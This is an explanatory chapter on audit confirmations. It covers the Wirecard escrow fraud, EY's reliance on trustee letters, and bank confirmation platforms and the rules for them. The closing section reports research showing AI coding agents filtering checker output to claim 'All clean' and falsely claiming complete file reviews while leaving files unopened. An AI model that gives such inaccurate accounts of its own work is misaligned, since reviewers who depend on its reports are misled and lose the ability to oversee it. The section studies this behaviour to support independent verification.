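Wirecard processed some card payments itself and left others to partner companies, mainly Al Alam in Dubai, Senjo in Singapore and PayEasy in the Philippines. On paper, the partner business produced half of Wirecard's revenue and all of its profits, according to The Irish Times' *EY audit failings on Wirecard laid bare in ‘dynamite’ report*. After the Financial Times alleged that some of the customers were fictitious, Wirecard's supervisory board hired the accounting firm KPMG to investigate.

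According to KPMG's *Report Concerning the Independent Special Investigation* (2020), Wirecard had promised to cover the partners' losses, for example when a card payment had to be reversed, and backed this promise with cash held by the trustee. The partners owed Wirecard its share of the fees. From 2016 to 2018 they supposedly paid about €1 billion of it into the trustee's accounts, and they paid only €85 million into Wirecard's own accounts at Wirecard Bank. KPMG could trace the €85 million on bank statements, but not the €1 billion.

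A deposit against losses is an ordinary business arrangement, and it also explained why such a profitable business produced so little visible cash. If the sales were invented, as prosecutors allege, the escrow accounts served the same purpose as Bonlat's account at Parmalat, which was to show, on paper, cash that had never come in.

Wirecard's bookkeeping made the trustee's letters look more reliable than they were. KPMG found that Wirecard didn't record individual payments into the escrow accounts. Each quarter the trustee confirmed a balance, and Wirecard adjusted its books to that figure in a single entry. For example, if the books showed €300 million in September and the trustee confirmed €340 million in December, Wirecard would record €40 million of payments from its partners. The auditor would then compare €340 million in the books with €340 million in the letter. KPMG found no differences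 between the two sets of figures, which was to be expected because both came from the trustee.

### What EY obtained each year

The German parliament's inquiry into Wirecard appointed a team from the accounting firm Rödl & Partner, led by Martin Wambach, to examine EY's audit files. Rödl & Partner's *Bericht über die Ergebnisse des Ermittlungsauftrags* (2021) judges the work by the German auditing standards that EY applied, not by ISA 505. Together with KPMG's report, it gives a fairly complete picture of the evidence for each year's accounts:

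- 2014: The escrow accounts didn't exist yet. Three partners confirmed that they owed Wirecard €128.4 million in total, without the slightest deviation from its books.
- 2015: Wirecard set up the accounts, with Citadelle Corporate Services in Singapore as trustee. EY's evidence for the balances was the trust agreements and Citadelle's confirmations, which Citadelle hadn't addressed to EY. In one of them, Citadelle named a different Wirecard subsidiary as the owner of the money from the one that had signed the trust agreement.
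- 2016: Citadelle again addressed its confirmations to someone other than EY. It attributed €41.5 million to Al Alam in an account that otherwise belonged only to Senjo's business. For that account EY had no confirmation at the year-end, only one for 22 November, showing €84 million.
- 2017: EY again had confirmations from Citadelle. Wirecard stopped using the Senjo account for the partner business, but EY's files contained nothing on where its money had gone.
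- 2018: KPMG, which doesn't name the trustee, could support the balances only with the trustee's own confirmations.
- 2019: A new trustee took over, and EY received confirmations in the names of two other banks.

The partners also confirmed the escrow balances to EY. Their figures often differed from Wirecard's at first, but only in how they split the total between unpaid bills and money in escrow.

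Rödl & Partner found nothing in the files to show that Citadelle had sent its 2015 and 2016 confirmations directly to EY. If they came through Wirecard, they wouldn't have counted as confirmations under ISA 505. The letterheads also carried two different email addresses, one of which had no company name after the @ sign, only "com.sg".

EY's own background check on Senjo contained the most useful clue. An identity number in the documents showed that the man who signed one of Citadelle's confirmations in May 2016 was also the company secretary of Senjo's Asian payments company. So EY's files linked the trustee to one of the companies whose payments the trustee was supposed to be holding. Rödl & Partner found no sign that EY followed this up.

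The Irish Times (2023), citing documents and testimony by the chief witness in the criminal trial, reported that a Citadelle director made a statement in March 2016 that almost exposed the fraud, because the people involved in Singapore, Dubai and Munich had failed to coordinate. Wirecard's managers scrambled for an explanation, and the director then confirmed to EY that he did hold the cash. The NFA had accepted a similar correction at Peregrine. The Citadelle director's first statement may have been true, but asking him again was unlikely to settle the question because he had supplied both versions.

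The year before, EY had already let management act as its go-between with an outside party. In March 2015 its forensic specialists were trying to establish whether PayEasy existed. A colleague in the Philippines visited the address Wirecard had given and found that PayEasy had moved out. At 7.26 a.m. on 13 March, the colleague reported that the country's companies regulator couldn't say whether PayEasy was still active. By 9.27 someone signing as PayEasy's financial controller had emailed an explanation to Jan Marsalek, Wirecard's chief operating officer. Marsalek forwarded it to the chief financial officer, who forwarded it to EY at 9.58. Rödl & Partner inferred that EY had told Wirecard's management about its doubts, and found no evidence that EY checked the email.

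### Whether EY asked the Singapore bank

In June 2020 the Financial Times reported that EY hadn't checked between 2016 and 2018 with OCBC, the Singapore bank that supposedly held the money. The report, which The Irish Times published as *EY failed to ask for Wirecard bank statements for three years*, cites unnamed people with first-hand knowledge who said EY had relied on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard.

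Both expert examinations support the newspaper report. Rödl & Partner list no evidence from a bank for the escrow balances in the 2015 to 2017 audits. KPMG, which also inspected documents at EY's offices, asked for bank statements or bank confirmations for 2016 to 2018 and received none. Either team could have missed something, and Rödl & Partner, who treated undocumented work as not done, warned that other documents might exist. But a genuine bank confirmation would have settled much of what KPMG was investigating, so Wirecard and EY had strong reason to produce one. The newspaper report is very probably right, and the lack of bank evidence seems to have begun a year earlier, with the 2015 accounts.

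An honest answer from OCBC would probably have ended the fraud. According to PYMNTS, another unnamed source said Wirecard had no banking relationship with OCBC and the trustee had no escrow account there. OCBC declined to comment at the time.

EY has cited Singapore's bank secrecy laws, according to The Irish Times. These laws may have been an obstacle to a letter sent without the customer's permission, but they protect the customer, who can normally allow the bank to answer. EY could have asked Citadelle, the supposed customer, to authorise OCBC to reply. A refusal would have been hard to explain, because Citadelle was already disclosing the balance itself.

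### The second trustee and the Philippine banks

Citadelle ended its relationship with Wirecard in late 2019, while KPMG was investigating, and stopped answering questions. On Citadelle's recommendation, Wirecard gave the accounts to an Asian law firm. KPMG asked for evidence that anyone had checked either trustee's reliability but received none. Wirecard's management board did not record its decision to appoint the law firm until 20 February 2020, months after the change.

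The money had supposedly moved to two banks in the Philippines. Scanned statements showed that four accounts in the new trustee's name each received €1,000 in early December and a much larger sum on 16 December. The statements didn't mention Wirecard, so KPMG visited the banks. On 4 March 2020, a branch employee at one of them said that the balances were held for Wirecard. This reassurance was false, although visits to banks had helped to uncover the fraud at Longtop.

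In mid-March EY received letters in the names of both banks confirming that Wirecard companies owned the money. The letters looked like the evidence that had been missing for years. KPMG had seen only scans of them and still wanted each bank to reply to it directly, from the central office responsible for such inquiries. It said the pandemic had delayed those replies.

KPMG had also noticed that, for both accounts at one bank, the confirmed balance was €1,000 lower than the statements implied. KPMG was told that the first €1,000 belonged to the trustee, and that the bank had left it out because it was confirming only Wirecard's money. The bank could have done that if it kept separate records of ownership. But the statements showed no owner except the trustee, so somebody should have asked the bank how it knew which €1,000 to leave out.

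KPMG reported on 27 April that it could not determine whether the partner revenues for 2016 to 2018 existed. Wirecard's *Key aspects of the KPMG report on the independent special review* (2020), published six days later, described the same revenues as "verified" to the standard of an annual audit. It listed the confirmations from partners and trustees among the documents supplied, but KPMG had explicitly refused to treat those confirmations as sufficient.

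Six weeks later, on 18 June, Wirecard disclosed that EY couldn't obtain sufficient evidence for the €1.9 billion and that there were signs of spurious confirmations, according to BTW Media. The audit blog Ciferi reports that the Philippine banks had told EY that account statements it had previously seen were fabricated. A blog is weak authority for that exchange, but Wirecard's disclosure is consistent with it. On 22 June the board said the money probably didn't exist.

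### EY's defence

EY advised its partners to tell clients that the fraud was meant to "deceive investors and EY", according to The Irish Times' *EY prepares for backlash over Wirecard scandal*. There is good evidence for that. The Irish Times (2022) reported that Wirecard's former head of accounting admitted forging documents in early 2020 about a €50 million payment supposedly made from an escrow account, but denied any part in the wider fraud. KPMG and EY both received the forged documents.

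EY also did more than many auditors would have. It used forensic specialists in an ordinary audit, visited one partner a year, and made test purchases on merchants' websites. Rödl & Partner thought EY understood the importance of the partner business very well. They also found nothing unusual in how EY sent and received the partners' confirmations from 2015 to 2017, so EY appears to have controlled the confirmation channel for that part of the work.

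Most of these tests relied on evidence from the partners. EY followed a test purchase through screenshots of a partner's system, and it asked the partners whether they were independent of Wirecard. Rödl & Partner suggested that EY could have asked the merchants directly to confirm their business. Confirmation is meant to guard against deception, so the deception doesn't explain why EY went so long without an answer from the bank.

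The parliamentary committee concluded that EY had "seriously neglected" essential audit procedures, according to a translation published by European Investors. The committee relied mainly on the Rödl & Partner report but went further than it, since the report explicitly gives no verdict on the audits as a whole. The German audit regulator, APAS, reported EY to prosecutors. EY responded by quoting a prosecutor who saw too little evidence of criminal conduct. According to Olaf Storbeck of the Financial Times, the prosecutors objected that the quotation was out of context and that they were still examining the matter.

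### The court cases in 2025 and 2026

Investors have pursued EY partly because it can still pay. In February 2025 Bavaria's highest court kept claims against EY out of a collective test case about false information to investors, because Wirecard's managers, not EY, had published the accounts. Germany's Federal Court of Justice upheld that decision in October 2026, according to dpa-AFX's *Wirecard-Skandal*.

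The ruling doesn't clear EY, because investors can still sue it separately over its audit duties. In their statement *Anlegerklagen in Sachen Wirecard* (2026), the lead claimant's lawyers, Schirp Schmidt-Morsbach, welcome the chance to resume suspended suits in Munich. They acknowledge that the court has indicated EY is liable only for intentional harm contrary to public policy, which they think they can prove. That may be difficult, because the audit files show missed warnings much more clearly than intent.

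A Munich court declared Wirecard's 2017 and 2018 accounts void because they materially overstated the company's assets. The court didn't need to decide whether particular Asian bank confirmations were forged, according to BTW Media.

The criminal trial of Markus Braun, Wirecard's former chief executive, and two other managers began in December 2022. Braun denies the charges and says that the partner business was real and that Marsalek, who disappeared in 2020, and others stole the proceeds. The presiding judge said in September 2026 that the court had found no indication that the business existed, according to dpa-AFX's *Wirecard-Prozess* (2026). In November, dpa-AFX's *Urteil im Wirecard-Prozess in Sicht* (2026) reported that the court had shown forged account balances to the defendants, but no document that proves Braun's involvement beyond doubt. By 1 December, a verdict seemed unlikely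 before 2027, according to dpa-AFX's *Terminprobleme* (2026).

The outcome of Braun's case matters very little to the lesson about confirmations. Whether the money was stolen or never existed, it wasn't in the escrow accounts, and the bank could have told the auditor that.

### Four questions about a trustee

Auditors have to choose a confirming party who knows about the item, and a trustee can seem to qualify. It is the right party to ask about the terms of the trust, such as who may withdraw the money and what claims the partners have on it. It is the wrong party to rely on for whether the money exists. Four questions would have exposed the difference at Wirecard:

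| Question | Answer at Wirecard | What EY could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the money? | Supposedly a bank, in accounts the trustee managed | Ask the bank, at an address found independently |
| Who appointed the trustee? | Wirecard, with no evidence of vetting | Run the same background check as on the partners |
| Who pays the trustee? | Unclear, but its signatory also held a post at Senjo | Ask for the fee agreement and a list of related clients |
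| Who can verify the balance? | The bank, but Wirecard had no agreed right to statements | Have the trustee authorise the bank to answer |

Rödl & Partner found that the trust agreement gave Wirecard no right to bank statements, bank confirmations or even proof that the trustee had opened the accounts. It is hard to see why an honest company would leave hundreds of millions of euros with a small firm on those terms. EY could have raised this after reading the agreement, without contacting anyone in Singapore.

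The questions about appointment and payment help an auditor judge how much a second confirmation adds. Suppose, with invented figures, that a partner would confirm a false escrow balance 10% of the time, and that a trustee would too. If they decide independently, both would confirm it 1% of the time, but if the same people control both, the figure stays at 10% and the second letter adds nothing. The signatory's post at Senjo was a reason to fear that the same people controlled the partner and the trustee.

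## Electronic confirmation platforms

EY went years without an answer from the bank that supposedly held Wirecard's money. Auditors who ask a bank to confirm a balance now often have to use an electronic platform such as Confirmation (formerly Confirmation.com), owned by Thomson Reuters. The platform's operator is an intermediary that holds neither the money nor the bank's records.

The most important feature of the Confirmation platform is its list of banks, which the platform has checked for itself, so the auditor doesn't need to get a bank's address from the audited company. Such a list would have kept Peregrine's auditor from sending requests to the post office box, but it wouldn't have made EY write to the bank instead of the trustee in the Wirecard audit.

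### One request from start to finish

Suppose the manufacturer's $40 million is at a bank that uses Confirmation. The auditor's firm first has to register, and the platform checks that the firm is genuine. This check mainly protects the bank, because a criminal could pose as an auditor to find out how much money a company has. Thomson Reuters advertises "internal procedures" for establishing who its users are, but doesn't describe those procedures.

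The auditor then picks the bank from the platform's list. In one such list, Thomson Reuters' *Asia Pacific Banks and Branches*, the Malaysian entries for Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley include an instruction to select the department at the bank's headquarters. An auditor who took the address from the client might have written to the local office instead.

Next, the manufacturer has to allow the bank to disclose the balance. The auditor sets up a profile for the manufacturer and names the people who may sign for it, as Thomson Reuters explains to banks. Those people receive an email and sign online or upload an image.

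This step protects the company's privacy more than the auditor's evidence. If somebody at the manufacturer uploads a forged signature, the bank discloses the balance without proper permission, but the balance is still correct. A manager with something to hide is more likely to delay signing, as Wasendorf did for a week. An employee of a Nordic bank, quoted by Thomson Reuters, likes Confirmation because the bank no longer has to check its customers' signatures. That saves work, but the bank then depends on the auditor to have named the right people.

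The request then goes to the staff the bank has chosen to answer it. Chris Schellhorn, then chief executive of Confirmation.com, said in Banking Exchange's *Online confirmation thwarts fraud, lowers errors* that most banks on the platform had a central unit for this. He said a bank might not want the request to reach the branch or relationship manager, who deals with the client and may have an interest in the answer. At Peregrine, Wasendorf got a copy of the bank's true reply from a banker who dealt with him regularly, which would have been harder with a central unit he had never met.

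Someone in the unit looks up the balance and enters it on the platform. The platform checks that the answer comes from the designated staff, and the auditor reads it there. Nobody at the manufacturer handles the request or the reply, although the people who signed know that the auditor is asking.

According to a product description credited to the company (*Paperless Confirmations Streamline Process*, CPA Practice Advisor, 2008), the platform also logs all transactions, which makes each participant accountable. In 2011, when the NFA held two contradictory forms for the same Peregrine account, a log like this would have shown that only one of them came from the bank.

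### Banks inside the network and respondents outside it

Thomson Reuters says auditors can use Confirmation to send confirmations "to anyone, anywhere in the world". It also says the platform has a global network of "validated responders", such as banks and law firms, who guarantee a response. The protection against false addresses applies only to this validated network.

Suppose the auditor also wants to confirm a $2 million debt with one of the manufacturer's customers. If the customer isn't in the network, the manufacturer will often supply the email address. The platform can then deliver the request securely to a mailbox that the manufacturer's finance director controls. The reply appears on the same screen as the bank's, so the auditor could easily give both the same weight. The auditor still has to check the address of any respondent outside the network against an independent source.

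Fraudsters can also choose which bank to name when they invent an account, so a platform's network may cover a much smaller share of fictitious accounts than of real ones. Suppose, with made-up figures, that 100 of 10,000 accounts are fictitious and that 95% of the real ones are at banks in the network. The fraudsters know about the platform, so they place 80 of the fictitious accounts at banks outside the network. Before the auditor sends any requests, the chance that an account is fictitious is about 14% at a bank outside the network (80 out of 575) and about 0.2% at a bank in it (20 out of 9,425).

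The network can also help auditors detect forged paper letters, because Thomson Reuters marks the banks that answer only through Confirmation, including Bank of America in Malaysia. A paper letter in the name of such a bank should make the auditor suspicious even if it looks genuine. The Bank of America letter that Parmalat's managers forged with a scanner would have failed this test if the bank had had the policy in 2003 and the auditor had known about it.

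### The company's figures

Thomson Reuters claims 1.5 million users, 16,000 audit firms, and 4,000 "banks and departments". It claims more than 4,300 banks and departments in *Streamline your confirmation responses* and 200,000 auditors in *Speed up and simplify your audit confirmations*.

Some of these figures may be old. Confirmation already reported more than 16,000 audit firms and 4,000 banks and departments when Thomson Reuters bought it in 2019, according to Accounting Today's *Thomson Reuters buys Confirmation in key move to expand audit capabilities*. Either growth has been slow since then, or nobody has updated the page. In 2014 the company reported about 700 banks and 12,000 accounting firms, so its earlier growth was much faster.

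Counting "banks and departments" also gives a higher total than counting banks alone. The Malaysian list has 13 entries from only eight banking groups, and HSBC appears four times.

### Whether Parmalat caused the shift

People who sell or write about Confirmation.com often use the Parmalat fraud to explain why the platform is needed. Malloy's trade article opens with the forged Bank of America letter, then presents the platform as the safer way to confirm. The 2008 product description also cites Parmalat. A reader could easily conclude from these accounts that auditors adopted online confirmation because of that fraud.

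The Parmalat fraud can't have prompted the invention of Confirmation.com. *Cloud-Based Audit Security Service Confirmation.com Sees Rapid Bank Adoption in 2014* (Confirmation.com, 2014) dates the company's founding to 2000, when Brian Fox was at Vanderbilt University's business school, and Accounting Today gives 2001. Parmalat's managers forged their letter in 2003, and Parmalat collapsed that December.

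The company behind the platform says it expanded rapidly when four of the ten largest banks began requiring the platform for all confirmation requests, starting in 2008. Parmalat had collapsed more than four years earlier, when the platform already existed, though the collapse might still have persuaded people to use it. In 2014 the company said it had handled more confirmations in the past twelve months than in its first eight years. This is consistent with slow early adoption, but many fast-growing businesses could say something similar.

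Four banks could make so much difference because even a small audit firm is likely to have a client that uses one of them. Suppose that 30% of companies have an account at one or more of the four, and that a firm has ten clients. If the clients choose their banks independently, the chance that the firm can avoid the platform is 0.7^10, or about 3%. Once the firm has an account, using it for other banks takes little extra effort. Other banks can then require the platform too, because most auditors are already on it.

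Banks probably joined to save time and money. To answer a customer's auditor by post, a bank has to open the letter, check the signature, find the right department and post a reply. The platform does much of this work and charges the auditors but not the banks. Fox attributed the growth to efficiency, even though he had reason to promote the platform as a protection against fraud. He also said that it restricts requests to authorised people. The number of banks tripled in the year to August 2014, soon after the Peregrine fraud, so publicity about the case may have helped.

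Bank of America is the strongest remaining evidence of Parmalat's influence, because the forgers used its name and it later stopped accepting paper requests. The forged letter may have contributed to that decision, but the cost of answering by post would explain the same decision at banks whose names had not been forged.

The large banks were already requiring the platform when the PCAOB first asked for views on a new confirmation standard in 2009, so changes to auditing standards did not cause that requirement. According to the SEC notice, commenters on the PCAOB's 2010 proposal cited the involvement of intermediaries as a reason to update the rules. The notice also states that many American banks, and a growing number elsewhere, now answer confirmation requests only through an intermediary.

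Auditors in the United States seem to have adopted electronic confirmation platforms mainly because banks refused requests sent in other ways. Frauds such as Parmalat helped sell the platforms, and auditing standards followed what auditors and banks were already doing.

### China's platform

Fraud seems to have played a larger part in China's move to electronic confirmation. The China Banking Association, the banks' self-regulatory body, launched a national platform with the Chinese Institute of Certified Public Accountants in December 2020. A lawyer for the banking regulator linked the launch to multiple frauds on Chinese capital markets, according to China Banking News' *China Launches Blockchain Services Platform for Bank Correspondence*. More than 100 banks and several dozen accounting firms had already applied to join.

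The association publishes the platform's operating rules, most recently in China Banking Association's *Banking confirmation service platform* (2025). They describe the identity checks in detail:

- The applicant submits a form bearing its official seal, its business licence, and a letter signed by its legal representative.
- The platform's managers verify the identity of the individual who handles the application.
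- They compare an accounting firm with the accountants' official register, and a bank with the regulator's register of financial licences.
- If the documents later turn out to be wrong, they suspend the service until the applicant corrects them.

The licence register shows that a bank exists, but the seal, the letter and the personal identity check have to establish that the applicant works for it. China-Biotics gave BDO a contract with the wrong company's seal on it, so the seal alone wouldn't be enough.

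Under the rules, the auditor also gets a reminder if the audited company hasn't authorised a request after three working days. Once the company authorises it, the bank has three working days to object to the request as improper, and otherwise has to treat it as valid. If the bank hasn't replied after seven working days, it gets a reminder.

The platform permanently deletes each reply 20 days after the process ends. An auditor who hasn't downloaded the reply by then has to send a new request. Deletion limits how much confidential information the platform holds, but afterward a reviewer can't check the copy in the auditor's file against the platform's copy. The platform uses a blockchain, a shared record that is hard to alter unnoticed, which might help show whether a stored reply has changed, depending on what the blockchain contains.

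Ledger Insights' *China Banking Association launches blockchain to verify bank audit letters* cites Wirecard as an example of the problem the platform addresses. The platform would have helped there only if EY had asked the bank to confirm the balance and the bank had been a member. The blockchain would also preserve any false balance entered on it.

It is unclear how much choice Chinese banks have about joining the platform. Under the association's rules, they apply to join and can ask to leave if they give reasons. But in April 2025 the Ministry of Finance and the financial regulator issued a joint notice on speeding up digital confirmations (Digital Policy Alert, *Ministry of Finance adopted Notice on accelerating digital development of bank confirmations*, 2025). One of its goals is to increase the number of institutions on the platform, according to GMT8 Press' *Ministry of Finance,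 Banking Regulatory Commission* (2025). This looks more like official pressure than a legal duty, though a bank may see little difference when the pressure comes from its regulator.

### Malaysia, India and bank data feeds

The Malaysian Institute of Accountants chose a local technology company, Extol, to supply its platform, eConfirm.my, and launched it with the company in June 2020. The institute's president said the platform would address delays in banks' replies (Malay Mail, 2020). In a speech, he said the institute had looked at global providers and then held an open tender (Malaysian Institute of Accountants, 2020). He said it chose Extol after considering the local banks' technical requirements, the location of the servers, and the fee, which was much lower than a global supplier's.

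Extol has exclusive rights to run eConfirm.my for 12 years, according to The Edge Markets' *AppAsia hits all-time high, launches online bank confirmation platform*. Its parent company described eConfirm.my as a commercial platform with large banks such as Maybank as clients, which suggests that banks choose whether to join. Government auditors joined by agreement almost three years later, according to The Edge Markets' *National Audit Department joins AppAsia’s eConfirm.my platform* (2023).

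Malaysia's national platform, eConfirm.my, hasn't replaced Thomson Reuters' Confirmation there. Thomson Reuters lists Citibank, HSBC and several other foreign banks in Malaysia as answering only through Confirmation. It also lists Maybank's global markets department, although Maybank was an early client of eConfirm.my. An auditor may therefore need both platforms if a client has accounts at several banks.

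India's Digital Balance Confirmation Portal comes from the Indian Banks' Association, with help from the accountants' institute, and is hosted by National e-Governance Services (TaxGuru, *Digital Bank Confirmation Portal for Auditors & Auditees*, 2025). To register, a user at the audited company needs a one-time password, which is sent to a phone number or email address already registered with the bank (Bank of Maharashtra, *Balance Confirmation Platform*). On Confirmation, the auditor names the signers, so the Indian method seems better at establishing that the person giving permission acts for the account holder.

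Some services take the balance straight from the bank's systems. Circit, a private company that competes with Confirmation, offers both ordinary confirmations and a data feed that delivers balances and transactions once the audited company gives permission. European and British payment rules require banks to share data on payment accounts with authorised providers if the customer agrees, so a feed may work even when the bank hasn't signed up with the platform.

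With a feed, no bank employee has to type the balance, which removes one source of error and makes it much harder for a corrupt clerk to lie. But the company chooses which accounts to connect, so the FRC's warning about completeness applies.

| | Who runs it | Must banks use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | Thomson Reuters | No, but many banks that use it refuse other requests |
| China's national platform | The banking association launched it and sets the rules | Banks apply to join, under official pressure |
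| eConfirm.my | Extol, with exclusive rights from the accountants' institute | Apparently not |
| Data feeds such as Circit's | Private companies | European and British banks must share some account data if the customer agrees |

### The intermediary test in AS 2310

A platform keeps the audited company out of the exchange by routing confirmations through another company. Under the PCAOB's AS 2310, either the auditor or the bank may engage this intermediary, but the auditor has to evaluate it either way. Appendix B of the standard sets out three steps for this evaluation.

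First, the auditor has to understand the platform's controls against interception and alteration. At Confirmation, these would include checks on new banks, restrictions on who can answer for a bank, and protection of replies on their way to the auditor.

Second, the auditor has to determine that the controls are well designed and work in practice. Suppose a platform requires its staff to call every new bank, on a number from an official register, before adding it to the list. That control is well designed, but if staff called only 25 of the last 40 banks, it isn't working in practice, and an impostor might be among the other 15.

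Third, the auditor has to ask whether the audited company could override the controls, for example because it owns part of the platform or has contractual rights over it. The clearest example is Thomson Reuters, which owns Confirmation. Its auditor would have a strong reason not to use Confirmation to check the company's bank balances. The auditor of a bank should also consider whether the bank helps to run a platform. Several large Chinese banks helped to draft the rules for China's national platform, though drafting rules is very different from being able to change a reply.

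Auditors usually rely on a SOC report instead of inspecting a platform themselves. In a SOC report, an independent accounting firm reports on a service provider's controls. A SOC 1 report covers controls that matter to customers' financial reporting, and a SOC 2 report covers security and related subjects. Some reports cover only the design of the controls on one date, while others also test whether the controls worked over several months. To complete the second step, the auditor needs a report that includes those tests, or some other tests of the controls. In *Streamline your audit confirmation responses*, Thomson Reuters says that Confirmation has SOC 1 and SOC 2 examinations twice a year.

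### What the PCAOB staff warned in March 2022

The old American standard didn't mention intermediaries, but auditors who used them still had to keep control of their confirmations. PCAOB (2022) announced on 21 March that some firms "were not giving any consideration" to whether they had done so. *PCAOB Warns Auditing Firms About Risks of Using Outside Service Providers*, in The Trusted Professional, lists the PCAOB staff's published examples of what had gone wrong. Some firms hadn't evaluated the SOC report properly or considered the period it covered. Others had overlooked additional relevant controls or hadn't coordinated their procedures.

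The period a SOC report covers matters because the platform may change after it ends. Suppose a report covers the year to 30 September and the auditor sends requests in January. If in November the platform changed how it registers banks, the report's tests would not cover the new method. The staff suggested asking the provider about changes since the end of that period. Appendix B now similarly requires the auditor, when relying on tests from an earlier date, to consider how much time has passed and what has changed.

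The staff also suggested evaluating "complementary user entity controls", which are steps a provider assumes its customers will take. For example, an audit firm might have to close the accounts of employees who leave. If it doesn't, a former employee could still read clients' bank balances, even if the platform itself is secure.

Many firms did this work centrally instead of leaving it to each audit team. That makes sense for the first two steps in Appendix B, because the platform's controls are the same for every client. But the third step is to assess whether the audited company could override the platform, and head office can't decide that once for all clients because the answer depends on the company.

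Ho noted in *New PCAOB Resource Covers Audit Firm's Use of Service Providers* that the resource wasn't official staff guidance. Auditors still had a practical reason to read it, because PCAOB staff said in *Staff Overview for Planned 2022 Inspections* (2022) that inspectors would look at how auditors kept control of confirmations.

### If the platform fails the test

The consequences under AS 2310 depend on the reason for the failure. If the platform's controls don't work, the auditor may still use it if other procedures address the risk. For example, the auditor might find the bank's telephone number independently and call to check the balance. Asking the platform's managers for reassurance isn't enough. If the audited company could override the controls, the standard offers no such remedy, and the auditor should not use the platform.

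The auditor then has to send the request another way. That may be impossible, because a bank that answers only through the platform will ignore a letter. In that case, the auditor can use a login issued by the bank or, if that fails, perform alternative procedures.

This fallback might work for one audit, but it would be hard to use for thousands at once. If the auditors of every American listed company lost confidence in Confirmation in January, banks would get a surge of requests for logins during the busiest part of the audit season.

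### Fees, errors and missing accounts

Dependence on one supplier arises partly because the bank chooses which platform it will answer through, while the auditors pay the fee and presumably pass some of it on to their clients. The bank therefore has little reason to look for a cheaper platform. Malaysia's accountants avoided this problem by choosing the supplier themselves, with price as one of the criteria. But they also gave the supplier, Extol, exclusive rights for 12 years, which may have created a different form of dependence.

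Another competitor besides Circit is CCH Validate, which the publisher Wolters Kluwer sells as an alternative to tools "burdened by manual bank responses", according to TechIntelPro's *Wolters Kluwer Unveils CCH Validate for Faster Audits*. Manual responses are a real weakness, although Wolters Kluwer has a commercial interest in saying so. If a bank clerk types $40 million instead of $4 million, the response is wrong even though it is authenticated and encrypted. If the manufacturer's books also show $40 million, the auditor has no exception to investigate.

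Schellhorn said the error rate in the paper system could be "upwards of 40%". He didn't define "error" in the interview, and a missing signature is much less serious than a wrong balance. An online form can easily prevent missing signatures, but it can prevent wrong balances only if it takes the figures from the bank's records.

A bank employee who lies is also a legitimate user of the platform. Schellhorn described lying by bank employees as one of the two main kinds of confirmation fraud, along with control of the address. The banks' central units may be the best protection against it, for the same reason that asking head office might have helped at Longtop.

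Finally, a platform doesn't fix a request that leaves out an account or a loan. India's portal helps, since Bank of Maharashtra describes its certificates as covering all the company's assets and liabilities at the bank. But such a certificate wouldn't reveal an account at another bank that the auditor doesn't know the company uses.

### Evidence on effects

The main study that Thomson Reuters cites, Forrester's *Thomson Reuters Confirmation Drives Efficiency, Security, And Cost Savings For Banks*, measures efficiency. Thomson Reuters paid for the study, in which consultants interviewed five people at four organisations, and cites it for the claim that bank employees complete confirmations 50% to 60% more efficiently. The platform plausibly saves time, but five interviews commissioned by the seller are weak evidence for a precise figure.

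Thomson Reuters also advertises results from a large Brazilian bank, where response volume rose by 324% while staffing needs fell by 35%. Taken literally, these figures mean that each employee handled about 6.5 times as many responses as before (4.24 ÷ 0.65), far more than Forrester's estimate. The bank's figures and Forrester's probably measure different things, and the bank's volume may have grown for reasons other than the platform.

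The evidence that platforms catch fraud is even weaker. In its UK Finance entry, *Confirmation, part of Thomson Reuters*, the company claims to have helped identify "billions of dollars in financial statement fraud" but doesn't name the cases. Peregrine, its best-known success, involved about $215 million, and Wasendorf confessed before anyone confronted him with the bank's answer.

Researchers could test the claim better by studying the customers of the four large banks that began requiring the platform from 2008. This was close to an experiment, because those customers' auditors had to change method while the auditors of other companies didn't. If the platform catches fraud, more cases of fictitious cash should have come to light among those customers in the first year or two, and fewer afterwards. Invented bank accounts are rare, so there might be too few cases to show much. The comparison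 would also be difficult because a dishonest manager could move the fictitious account to a bank that still answered by post.

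## AI agents' reports compared with outside records

The reviewer of an AI agent's work is often in the same position as Grant Thornton at Parmalat, relying on evidence that the party under review controls. The agent does the task, writes the summary, and supplies the logs, screenshots and test output that support it. All of this is the agent's self-report, however many attachments it includes.

An attachment can be genuine and still mislead. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that ran Biome, a program that checks code for mistakes. The agent filtered Biome's output, kept the line "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." and reported "All clean." Biome can print that line even when it has found problems, and a later check did find a formatting error. A finance director who hands over only the first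 page of a real bank statement gives the auditor similar evidence.

To test a self-report, a reviewer needs a record that the agent didn't write. Researchers have mostly used either the transcript or the state of a database after the agent finished. The transcript is a log, kept by the software that runs the agent, of each command the agent issued and each result it got back. It is better evidence than the agent's summary, but because the agent still chooses the commands, the transcript can prove that a test passed without proving that it was the right test.

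### Claims of completed work

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents to review sets of files and then checked the transcripts to see which files the agents had opened. The five tasks included auditing the security of a billing service and vetting a collection of mathematical proofs. The researchers made sure all the files would fit in each model's working memory. They tested twelve models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in 1,140 runs.

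The check was lenient, because a file counted as opened if the agent saw a single line unique to it. Even so, agents left at least one file unopened in 774 runs (67.9%). In 409 of those runs the agent claimed a complete review, and in another 213 it didn't mention the gap, so 80.4% of the incomplete reviews were misleading. This share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

An agent's claim that it had done a complete review was therefore weak evidence that it had. Agents opened every file in 366 runs. Even if they claimed completeness in all 366, the claim would have been true in 366 of 775 cases, or 47%.

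The false claims also hid missed defects. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects that the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32% for agents that had opened everything. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more (77%), but they had warned the reader that their review was incomplete.

Some agents can hand parts of a task to other agents, called subagents. When Smyth and colleagues required six of the models to use subagents, the agents covered more files, but they still didn't disclose the gap in 83% to 100% of the reviews that remained incomplete. A main agent that passes on its subagents' reports is in a similar position to Deloitte, which gave an opinion on all of Parmalat while relying on Grant Thornton for the offshore companies.

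These rates come from demanding tasks. The researchers used large sets of files with scattered evidence, partly because simpler sets didn't reliably produce the behaviour.

Yang and colleagues compared coding agents' reports from real work with the transcript up to the point of each report. The reports came from SWE-chat, a collection of developers' conversations with coding agents, so the sample covers the agents those developers happened to be using rather than a chosen set of models. Of 435 reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond what the records supported.

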